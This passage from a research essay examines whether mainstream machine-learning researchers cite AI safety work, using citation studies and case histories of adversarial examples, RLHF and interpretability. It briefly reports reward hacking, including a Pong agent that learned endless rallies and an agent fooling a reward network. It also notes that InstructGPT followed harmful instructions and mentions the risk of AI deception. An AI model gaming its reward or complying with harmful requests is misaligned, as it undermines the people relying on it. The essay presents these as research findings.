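4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, estimated what proportion was relevant to safety, and discarded clusters below 40%. Eight remained, with 15,197 papers.

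| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Judged relevant (±10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
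| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour, learning from feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two rows have two estimates each because the main text and the appendix give different figures. Either way, the eight clusters held between about 12,400 and 12,700 relevant papers.

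AI safety had no single cluster. Robustness, interpretability and reward learning sat in separate clusters, and each area was itself divided. This doesn't show that papers in each speciality cite only one another, because the map divides all AI research this finely. Toner and Acharya count nearly 2,000 clusters that are mostly AI papers, with over 1.9 million papers between them, or roughly 950 per cluster, so any speciality of moderate size would get its own cluster.

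The fourth step also favours research that is isolated from other fields, so the method would miss safety work that mainstream research had absorbed. Toner and Acharya estimate that the five clusters they discarded at this step contained about 530 relevant papers, mixed in with work on other subjects. One of these clusters was mainly about natural language processing, and 16% of its 548 papers looked relevant, though they call that figure especially tentative because interpretability was hard to separate from ordinary language research. They also warn that reward-learning papers may be in general clusters on reinforcement learning.

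Toner and Acharya did not count the citations between their clusters and the rest of AI, but their figures allow a rough lower bound for one paper. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) had more than 6,000 citations and presumably belonged to the largest robustness cluster, which had 4,406 papers. Even if every other paper in the cluster cited it, about 1,600 citations must have come from elsewhere. Those may have come from the other two robustness clusters or from papers missing from the map, so the bound is weak evidence of mainstream interest.

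Most of the top-cited works in the eight clusters were also not written as the kind of safety research critics have in mind. In interpretability, the most cited by a wide margin was a 2014 paper on visualising image-recognition networks. In reward learning, the top three were a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations and two papers, from 2000 and 2004, on inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning an awkward fit for "AI safety" because much of the work seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

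### *Concrete Problems* among the books on the future

In an appendix, Toner and Acharya describe a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI. They judged 41% of these papers relevant to safety, enough to pass the 40% test, but the cluster had already failed an earlier test because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. It included philosophical work on superintelligence, studies of public attitudes to AI, futurism, and a small amount of technical safety research. The eight technical clusters together were twelve times as large.

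Its four most-cited works were as follows, in order:

- Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book that predicted machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. It was far ahead of the rest.
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).
- Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's account of the risks from machines much more intelligent than people.
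- Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), by a roboticist. Toner and Acharya suspect that many authors cited it for one observation, now called Moravec's paradox, that abstract thought takes a computer little effort while seeing and moving take a great deal.

*Concrete Problems* seems an odd fit for this cluster. Toner and Acharya describe it as written "by AI researchers for AI researchers", and contrast it with Kurzweil's book, which many people in AI regard with scepticism. Most of the references in *Concrete Problems* are to ordinary machine learning, so an algorithm that went by them should have put the paper in a machine-learning cluster. More likely, the algorithm placed it here because papers on AI risk and AI futures cited it heavily.

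This is the closest the study comes to showing that mainstream researchers passed over a safety paper addressed to them. The evidence is still not very strong, because the algorithm puts each paper in the closest cluster, which need not supply most of its citations. Suppose a paper has 300 citations from a cluster on AI futures and 10 from each of 70 machine-learning clusters. It would probably join the AI-futures cluster, even though 70% of its 1,000 citations came from machine learning.

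The placement suggests, without showing that machine-learning researchers ignored *Concrete Problems*, that no single speciality in the field had formed around the paper by 2021. By contrast, thousands of papers had gathered around the two that introduced adversarial examples. *Concrete Problems* set out five problems, and researchers working on safe exploration, for example, already had an older literature to cite.

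The ninth cluster also complicates the counting. A study that defined "AI safety" as the eight technical clusters would class *Concrete Problems* as outside the field, so a robustness paper that cited it would appear to be citing another field. If the study included the ninth cluster, it would count every citation of Kurzweil as a citation of safety research.

The clusters are also out of date. CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, and Toner and Acharya could only match each old cluster to the most similar new one. ETO, the CSET project that now runs the map, sorts publications into nearly 92,000 clusters by text similarity as well as citations. A paper can now join a cluster partly because of its wording, so the current clusters are weaker evidence of who cites whom. The old clusters also predate almost all the growth of safety research at the main conferences, which came after 2021.

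### How often do papers cite a safety article?

People who dispute the claim of neglect most often quote ETO's citation averages. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022 and that they averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. The next year's update, for 2018–2023, lowered the safety average to 28 and left the AI average at 16. A jump in new safety articles in 2023 probably explains at least part of the fall.

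ETO's broad definition of safety affects the averages. Besides explainability and bias, it includes implementing a specific notion of fairness, staff training, and systems that can coordinate with people. The first post listed gender bias and algorithmic fairness among its notable clusters, along with data poisoning and explainable machine learning. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that some people in the field had criticized this widening of the term beyond existential risk, while others had praised it. A high average for this collection could come largely from work on fairness and explainability, and very little from work on losing control of AI.

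According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the almanac's tables now cover 2019–2024. The newest safety tables give averages by country, organisation and company. The 11,829 safety articles with American authors make up 21% of the total, which implies around 56,000 overall. ETO publishes the same tables for AI as a whole, so safety research can be compared with all AI research by country. The last two columns below, calculated from ETO's totals and averages, leave out each country's top-cited articles (the most-cited 10% for their year).

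| Country | Safety, all articles | AI, all articles | Safety without top-cited | AI without top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 17.9 | 10.5 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 30.0 | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| Italy | 25.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

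Safety articles have the higher average in every row. The margin for all articles is 42% in the United States and 11% in Britain, both well below the 75% in ETO's worldwide figures for 2018–2023. The periods differ, but geography probably explains part of the gap. American authors, whose AI papers are cited more than most, contribute to 21% of safety articles and 14% of AI articles, while Chinese authors contribute to 12% and 25%.

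Safety articles still average more citations than AI articles when the top-cited articles are left out. In most countries this comparison slightly favors safety, because it removes a larger share of AI articles than of safety articles. In China the shares are almost equal, at 13.0% and 13.5%, and the remaining safety articles still average 14.2 citations, compared with 8.5 for the remaining AI articles. Age doesn't explain the lead either. Safety output grew faster than AI output in all seven countries, so safety articles are probably newer on average and have had less time to collect citations.

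The citation advantage of safety research over the average AI article is less impressive than it looks, because much AI research is not the kind of machine learning that appears at NeurIPS. ETO estimates that about 10% of English-language AI articles have a medical application. Large technology companies publish a good deal of core machine learning, and among their articles the safety advantage often disappears. At Meta, the average safety article has 70.5 citations, compared with 112.2 for the average AI article. At Nvidia, the figures are 61.2 and 102.7. Safety articles are also cited slightly less than the average AI article at Microsoft, IBM and Baidu, but more at Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba. Compared with other AI research from the best-known laboratories, safety research seems to be cited about as often or somewhat less.

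### Why the average does not identify the readers

An average citation count doesn't show where the citations come from. If each of ETO's first 30,000 safety articles had cited 33 others in the same set, the average would have been 33 even with no citations from outside. A closed community with long reference lists can therefore have a high average.

Safety output in 2022 was more than four times that of 2017, so many recent authors had a fairly small stock of earlier safety papers to cite. Each of those earlier papers would then collect many citations, even if only other safety authors cited it.

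A rough calculation suggests that some of the citations in ETO's figures came from outside AI safety. The 45,000 articles from 2018–2023, at 28 citations each, had received about 1.26 million. Suppose that a safety article has 40 references, about the usual number in language research, and that 40% of them are to its own field, as in the average broad field. The 45,000 articles would then have made at most 720,000 citations to one another. At least 540,000 would have come from other articles, including safety articles published from 2024 onwards. If the within-field share were 60%, this remainder would shrink to 180,000, and later safety articles could plausibly account for all of it. Under ordinary citing habits, it is therefore unlikely that all the citations came from within the field, but the calculation doesn't establish more than that.

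### Which fields do the citing papers come from?

ETO's posts and safety tables don't break down the citing papers by field. The best substitutes are two studies of interpretability research that examine whether its citations come from inside or outside that field.

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tests a complaint that interpretability and analysis research in natural language processing has little effect on how people build language systems. The researchers collected all the papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading language conferences, along with every paper that these cited or that cited them, 185,384 papers in total. The conferences had already assigned their own papers to tracks, or subject areas. For the rest, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. In two checks of how well it recognised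 interpretability papers, its accuracy was 78% and 88%.

To keep a few highly cited papers from skewing the comparison, Mosbach and colleagues used the Citation Success Index, the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. An interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a machine-translation paper from the same year. Only the tracks on ethics and large language models ranked above interpretability that year. ETO could report the same index for safety articles, since it describes the typical article better than an average does.

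Mosbach and colleagues also found that more than half of the citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track. This is not strong evidence of outside interest, because the 477 interpretability papers were only about 5% of the conference papers, and random citing would have drawn about 95% of their citations from other tracks. They say that interpretability does not stand out from the other tracks on this measure. It seems to be an ordinary branch of language research, neither neglected nor unusually popular with outsiders. Papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cited it more often than papers in other tracks did.

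Other papers cited the influential interpretability work mostly as background, but cited the most popular papers on other subjects mainly for their methods. Semantic Scholar, the database behind the study, marks some citations as highly influential on the citing paper. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 22 had at least one such citation to interpretability research. Some less-cited papers made deeper use of interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers that one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced, and over a third of those from outside the track proposed new methods.

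Mosbach and colleagues count any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally, whatever its motive, so few safety researchers would recognise all of these papers as part of their own field. They leave out ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They also acknowledge that much interpretability work appears on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's blog, which are not starting points for their citation graph.

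Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, compared citations from inside and outside explainable AI, a field that ETO counts as safety research. He collected 5,199 papers by searching for keywords and following citations, sorted them by discipline, and calculated what percentage of the citations to each discipline's papers came from outside explainable AI. The percentage was highest for papers in biology, engineering and law, and lowest for psychology, business and philosophy. A paper that uses an explanation method to study DNA is useful to biologists who have no interest in explanation itself, while a philosophical paper on what counts as an explanation mainly attracts people who work on explainable AI. Safety research as a whole may well divide in the same way, with outsiders citing its practical tools and mainly safety researchers citing its discussions of risk.

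Jacovi's lists also show how citations from other disciplines can mislead. Among the explainability papers in computer science, *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, a standard work of statistics, received the most citations from other disciplines. Next came a paper on measuring which variables matter in random forests, a common statistical method. The researchers citing these papers were using ordinary statistical tools, so their citations are not evidence of an interest in explaining AI. In economics, two works received almost 89% of the citations from other disciplines, including *The Shapley value*, a classic of game theory. ETO's safety tables avoid this error because they include only recent articles.

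Researchers could use ETO's labels to extend a direct count of citing papers beyond the main conferences. ETO publishes its labels for AI and AI safety as an add-on to OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works and their citations. Researchers could collect every work that cites a safety article and separate those labelled safety from those labelled only AI. They should also repeat the count without the articles on fairness and explainability, which ETO's labels do not separate from other safety articles.

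## Are the famous papers on robustness and RLHF safety papers or mainstream ones?

The two papers that made adversarial examples famous count as safety papers only by subject matter, since they were written by mainstream machine-learning researchers who gave no safety reason for the work. The two best-known papers on RLHF came from researchers who did give safety reasons, but later papers seem to cite them mostly for the training method. Whether a study finds that mainstream researchers read safety research therefore depends largely on how it labels these four papers.

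### Adversarial examples began as a puzzle

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described two oddities of networks that classify images. Researchers had tried to understand such networks by taking one internal unit at a time and collecting the pictures that activate it most. Szegedy's team found that random mixtures of units give equally coherent collections, so single units may have no special meaning. They also found that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. To find such changes, they searched for the smallest alteration r that gives a picture x a chosen wrong label l:

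minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l

Here f is the network's classification, and the pixel values must stay within their normal range. The search succeeded for every picture tested. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

The abstract and introduction present these findings as counter-intuitive properties of a successful technology and mention neither safety nor attackers. The team then tested whether adversarial examples could improve accuracy. Mixing them into the training of a small network that reads handwritten digits brought its error rate below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with only a standard technique against overfitting.

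A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Suppose an image has 150,000 inputs, the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, which is too small to see. The total then rises by 10.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and they turned this idea into a quick recipe for making adversarial examples.

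"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that a digit-reading network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples generated by the paper's method. After training on such examples, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%, and its error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. The paper describes the flaw as an opportunity to fix deep networks and compares its training method with dropout, a standard technique against overfitting. Its introduction gives no safety reason for the work.

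Later papers turned the puzzle into a contest between attack and defence. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites the 2013 paper along with a practical attack on systems whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, and a proposed defence against such attacks. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites it alongside methods for detecting altered images, weakening attacks by adding randomness, and proving that a small change cannot alter a network's answer. By the time of Toner and Acharya's 2022 study, the 2014 paper had more than 6,000 citations. Most of the researchers citing these papers seem to work on robustness and security, and their motives may vary.

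### Where *Concrete Problems* put robustness

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists robustness to distributional shift, rather than to attack, as one of its five problems. Its example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones and is still highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. Much of the work it reviews on this problem comes from statistics and econometrics.

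"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking. If a system's reward depends on a neural network's judgment, for instance of whether a room is clean, an agent that can fool the network can collect the reward without doing the work. The paper cites both adversarial-example papers here and suggests adversarial training as a partial remedy. Because it is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harm, it places deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems under "Security", in a list of related problems outside its scope. One of the works listed there describes an attack that the 2017 paper also cites.

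The 2016 paper therefore treats adversarial examples as a useful finding from a related field. Studies that count all research on adversarial attacks as safety research, such as those by ETO and by Toner and Acharya, use a wider definition than this founding document.

Even research on distributional shift has not become fully part of the safety field, although *Concrete Problems* made the topic one of its five problems. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), published nine years later, matches particular causes of distributional shift with particular safety problems and shows where a method made for one could serve the other. Its aim is to bring "these two research communities" closer together, so it still treats the people who study distributional shift as a separate group.

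However, the two groups of researchers were connected. *Concrete Problems* thanks Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2013 paper, for detailed feedback and Ian Goodfellow for helpful discussions. Three of its six authors worked at Google, as did Goodfellow, Szegedy and Sutskever when they wrote about adversarial examples.

### From robot backflips to chatbots

RLHF also has mainstream ancestors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) acknowledge "a long line of work" on learning from people's ratings or rankings. Most of the studies they name date from 2009 onwards. One of the most similar trained systems on simple control problems with four degrees of freedom, and another used simulated feedback instead of real people. They describe their main contribution as making the idea work with deep learning on much harder tasks.

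Their method runs three processes at once.

1. An agent acts in a video game or a simulated robot body and tries to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A reward predictor, which is a second neural network, learns from these choices and supplies the reward that the agent tries to earn.

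The reward predictor assumes that people prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by 1, the person should choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. The formula follows a model of paired comparisons that two statisticians published in 1952, and it resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned nearly as well as they did from the tasks' true rewards. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

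The introduction to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives both a mainstream and a safety reason for the work. The mainstream reason is that many tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and overcoming this would "greatly expand the possible impact" of deep reinforcement learning. The safety reason is that the same difficulty underlies worries about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems, for which the paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

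The link to safety is stronger than those few sentences suggest. Two of the paper's six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, also wrote *Concrete Problems*, which proposed testing whether an agent could learn to play Atari games from a small number of reward signals. The 2017 experiments also used Atari games, with about 5,500 human comparisons for each game. The 2017 paper also reports a small case of the kind of failure that *Concrete Problems* warned about. When the reward predictor learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

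The reference list, by contrast, looks like that of a mainstream reinforcement learning paper. Of its 45 entries, only four concern the risks of advanced AI or aligning AI with people's goals, while about 20 are earlier studies of learning from human judgments or preferences.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked on OpenAI's alignment team, and two of them, Christiano and Jan Leike, had also co-written the 2017 paper. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked a model's answers. The team trained GPT-3 first on the examples and then, by reinforcement learning, on a reward predicted from the rankings. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

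People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge a second line of earlier work, in which language researchers used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation, story generation and several other tasks between 2016 and 2020.

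### Three ways to label a paper

Researchers could classify these as safety papers by at least three criteria: whether the authors say they are trying to reduce harm from AI, whether the topic is safety, whatever the authors' reasons, or whether the authors work with or take money from organisations that specialise in safety.

| Paper | Stated motive | Topic | Authors' community |
|---|---|---|---|
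| Szegedy and colleagues (2013) | Mainstream | Safety | Mainstream |
| Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) | Mainstream | Safety | Mainstream |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Safety | Safety | Mixed |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Both | Safety | Safety |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Safety | Safety | Safety |

The topic column uses a broad definition of AI safety that includes robustness and reward learning. If safety meant only the study of advanced systems that act against people's intentions, the adversarial-example papers would probably count as mainstream. The RLHF papers would be borderline, because a definition that included the 2017 paper by subject would probably also include every later method of training on preferences, such as DPO, which many ordinary language-modelling papers use.

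A paper's stated motive comes closest to what people usually mean by a safety paper, but authors do not always state their motive. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that nobody needs to invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that invoking it can make the discussion needlessly speculative. Someone who agreed might write a paper out of fear of catastrophe and never mention that fear. Authors can also add a passing reference to alignment for the benefit of readers or reviewers. A language model that labels papers by their abstracts may therefore easily mislabel them in either direction.

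*Concrete Problems* shows how hard it can be to classify a paper by the community it came from. Its authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they describe a separate "futurist community", including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as one of several other groups interested in AI safety. By their own description, they belong to machine learning. Yet one of them had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on the risks of advanced technology, and the paper became one of the safety field's best-known works.

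The study must apply the same rule to the citing papers as to the cited paper. Suppose a 2018 paper on defending image classifiers against adversarial examples cites the 2013 paper. Both are safety papers if classified by topic, and both are probably mainstream papers if classified by motive, so the citation stays within one field either way. Because the robustness literature is large, the choice of rule could make safety research look very big or very small without showing much about whether mainstream authors read it.

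The citation would count as mainstream interest in safety only if the study labelled the cited paper by topic and the citing paper by motive. This could happen by accident, for example if whoever compiled the data added the famous papers to a list by hand and used a classifier to label the rest.

Citations of the RLHF papers are more likely to cross between the fields. Many papers that use RLHF are about applications such as translation or coding, and their authors have no link to a safety organisation. If such a paper cites Ouyang's team, the citation counts as mainstream to safety under all three rules.

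### What a citation to the 2017 paper usually means

The best available citation figures for these papers are minimum counts and rankings. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the 2017 and 2022 papers each had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranked the 2017 paper as the 15th most influential of NeurIPS 2017, based on citations in research papers and patents as of March 2026.

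The 2017 paper probably gained much of this standing because of language models. Toner and Acharya's study used a research map that predates InstructGPT, and the paper was not among the study's three most-cited works on reward learning, even though "human feedback" was one of the search terms. This is only indirect evidence, because the map may have placed the paper in another cluster. Yearly citation counts from Semantic Scholar or a similar database would show directly how many of its citations came after InstructGPT appeared in 2022.

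Citing papers use the 2017 paper in different ways. Leike and colleagues, some of whom had helped to write it, cite it in a research programme on aligning agents with their users' intentions, so they plainly engage with its safety argument. Ouyang and colleagues, though they were OpenAI's alignment team, cite it in the introduction of their 2022 paper as the source of the training method, and in the literature review as work on simple simulated robots and Atari games. For the claim that RLHF could help to align systems more capable than people, they instead cite three 2018 papers, including the one by Leike's team.

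Papers further from the safety field may not cite the 2017 paper at all. *InstructionCP* (2024), which is about transferring language models to a new language, discusses training from human feedback without mentioning the 2017 paper, even though the method descends from it. Instead, it credits Ouyang's team with formally outlining the RLHF algorithm and then describes three later methods, including DPO. It also says there that RLHF helps models follow instructions and may reduce toxic output, but does not mention superhuman systems. As a technique becomes standard, authors tend to cite its best-known recent version, so citations to the original understate its influence.

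Course materials also describe the paper as a method. Rifaki's *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List*, a Stanford list last updated in April 2026, puts it third, after the InstructGPT and DPO papers, and describes the subject as training models from human preferences "instead of hand-designed reward functions".

Smart and colleagues come closest to a systematic test. Their group includes Shazeda Ahmed, whose earlier work described AI safety as an epistemic community. To study what alignment researchers mean by "human values", they started with four papers they consider canonical: the 2017 paper, the InstructGPT paper, and two Anthropic papers on training helpful and harmless assistants. Using Semantic Scholar, they gathered 576 papers from 2016–2024 that cited these four and met a criterion based on the term "value alignment". They kept the 94 that used the term more than in passing.

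About one in six of the papers they gathered made values a central subject. The proportion among all papers that cite the four must be smaller, since each of the four has over 1,000 citations and the 576 had already passed a filter for the term. The 16% is also rough. Smart's team says that limited time partly determined the sample size, so some of the papers they left out might have qualified. They don't make clear whether a paper had to cite all four or only one.

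The 94 papers mostly adopted the technique. 82% of them use people's preferences as a proxy for their values, usually by having a person or another model pick the better of two answers. Smart's group sees this as a serious defect, because it reduces something that varies between cultures to binary choices. 79% of the papers never define or describe what they mean by values, though that figure is uncertain because pairs of annotators agreed on the question only 75% of the time. Some of the papers do treat alignment as protection against catastrophe or a step towards superintelligence, so some readers also encounter the safety argument.

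This study covers citations from alignment papers, which most classification rules would count as safety research, so it cannot show why mainstream authors cite the 2017 paper. But they are unlikely to engage with the safety argument more than alignment researchers do. A direct test would be to read the sentences that mention the 2017 paper in a random sample of several hundred citing papers and record whether each one uses the method, describes the history of the field or discusses misaligned goals.

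### Is RLHF safety work at all?

Some people would not count the RLHF papers as safety research, because they think the papers mainly made AI products more capable. Excluding them would weaken the case that mainstream machine learning cites safety work, since they are among the strongest evidence for it.

Ouyang's team gives several reasons to regard RLHF as safety research. They say that much of the earlier alignment research was theoretical or confined to toy problems, and that testing a technique on systems customers use shows researchers what works. They also call RLHF an important building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They stress the importance of a low "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when developers align it. A company might refuse to use a technique that made its models worse, so a technique with a low tax is more likely to make systems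 safer in practice. Their own models did worse on some standard language tests after RLHF, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning.

Critics reply that the product took priority. Smart and colleagues quote one who argues that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise" because companies have financial incentives. Some safety researchers add that the wider field became interested in alignment only when it made language models useful. In their view, RLHF made models good enough to sell without giving developers much assurance that the models could be trusted.

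The InstructGPT results can support classifying the paper as either safety or mainstream research. The final reinforcement-learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3, and the model became much more useful. This can be used to argue that alignment takes little computation, and equally that RLHF was an efficient way to improve a product. Ouyang's team concluded that investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the tasks its customers wanted done.

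InstructGPT's safety results were mixed. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. It also followed harmful instructions in most cases, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that making models better at following instructions also makes them easier to misuse.

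The two sides disagree partly about what would have happened without the safety researchers. If language researchers would soon have scaled up human feedback anyway, the safety field deserves less blame for speeding up AI development, but also less credit for making models better behaved. The earlier work on dialogue and translation makes it plausible that they would have, though none of it matched the scale of InstructGPT.

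The other disagreement is about whether RLHF will still work on much more capable systems. RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better, and the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time on ordinary requests. Ouyang's team accepts that its approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Supporters hope that AI systems can help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone, which would make RLHF part of the solution. If AI systems can't do this, the critics' description of RLHF as mainly a way to improve products will look much more accurate.

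A citation study could not easily label papers by their effect on safety, because people may not agree on that effect for years. Stated motives are at least on the record. In a footnote, Ouyang's team notes that companies commonly train models on human data before releasing them, and says its own work differs in its purpose, which was to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. By that test, a company that followed the same procedure only to improve its customer-service chatbot would be doing ordinary machine learning.

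## Do safety-motivated and academic interpretability researchers cite each other?

Interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main machine-learning conferences, according to the 2026 count of accepted papers. One community working on it grew out of academic research on language and vision. The other, which usually calls its work mechanistic interpretability, grew up around AI laboratories and safety forums. Nobody appears to have counted the citations between them, and the conference count doesn't separate their papers because it sorts by subject. Reference lists and the accounts of people involved suggest that laboratory and forum researchers overlooked a good deal of academic work until about 2023. Since then, the two communities have cited each other on shared topics and begun to write papers together.

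### What each community set out to do

Language researchers mostly wanted to know what neural networks learn about grammar and meaning. One of their standard methods is probing, in which a researcher feeds sentences to a trained model, records its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and trains a small classifier to predict from them a property of each sentence, such as its length or the grammatical role of a word. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may never use it. Some early probes were so poorly controlled that they seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model.

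Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reconstruct the computation a model performs, much as a programmer might work out the source code of a compiled program. The best-known example of their work is the induction head. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model predicts "B". Researchers at Anthropic traced this to pairs of attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier text. One head searches for an earlier "A", and another attends to whatever followed it. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers hope such knowledge will make AI safer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites the risk that future systems might deceive people.

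The two communities differ more in aims than in methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers had also linked behaviour to single neurons and attention heads, and had often tested these links by intervening on the model. The laboratory approach was new in computer vision, where it began, but in language research it continued existing work.

### How "mechanistic" came to describe people

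Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of web articles about image networks. He wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. A senior colleague at Google had told Olah that he had lost all interest in interpretability because of saliency maps. Olah's group moved to Anthropic and, in 2021, turned to language models, which an established community was already studying.

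Machine-learning researchers in general paid little attention to language research then. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers referred to CVPR, a leading vision conference, as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that finds the causal steps inside a model that lead from input to output;
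- any research on a model's internals;
- any research by members of the community that grew up around the term;
- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Using "mechanistic" to refer to a community can produce odd classifications. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He considered activation patching mechanistic. This technique copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. But he did not consider ROME mechanistic, even though it uses activation patching to edit what a model knows. He also credited activation patching to the 2022 ROME paper, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020, so a newcomer who relied on the guide would have cited the wrong paper.

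Until mid-2023, most researchers in this community shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers didn't know the work existed, and the community may have taken their absence as a lack of interest. When the community began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained on social media that it kept reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of the main workshop on interpreting language models, wrote that one paper "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years.

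Language researchers nevertheless began to describe their own work as mechanistic, partly because students wanted to work on it and funders were paying for it. A study therefore can't identify a paper's community from the word in its title. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead identified it by how the lead authors had entered the field, either through the mechanistic and alignment communities or through the ACL's interpretability community. A citation study could use the same rule, but this would require researching the authors' careers.

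### What language researchers take from interpretability

Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations to interpretability papers in language research come from outside the subject, but their classifier may have inflated that share. When they checked it against papers they had labelled by hand, every error put an interpretability paper in another subject. They regard the resulting estimates as conservative, but this kind of error raises the outside share, because citations from the misclassified papers are counted as outside citations.

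A second count avoids the problem by using only papers from the ACL and EMNLP conferences, whose organisers had recorded each paper's subject area. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers, so nearly two-thirds still came from papers on other subjects.

The share of references that go to interpretability papers varies widely by subject. Counting only references to other papers in the two conferences, it is 11.2% in papers on large language models and 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis. Interpretability papers make up about 5% of the conference papers, so the propensities are roughly 2.2 and 0.25. Both are well above 0.1, the level that would suggest isolation.

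Mosbach's team also measured betweenness centrality, which is high for papers that lie on many of the shortest citation paths between other papers. Interpretability had the second-highest median of any subject, behind large language models. This suggests that interpretability papers connect different parts of language research.

The team also surveyed 138 people in language research between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. The table gives the share of each group who said interpretability research affected their work in a given way.

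| Effect on respondents' work | Work on interpretability | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
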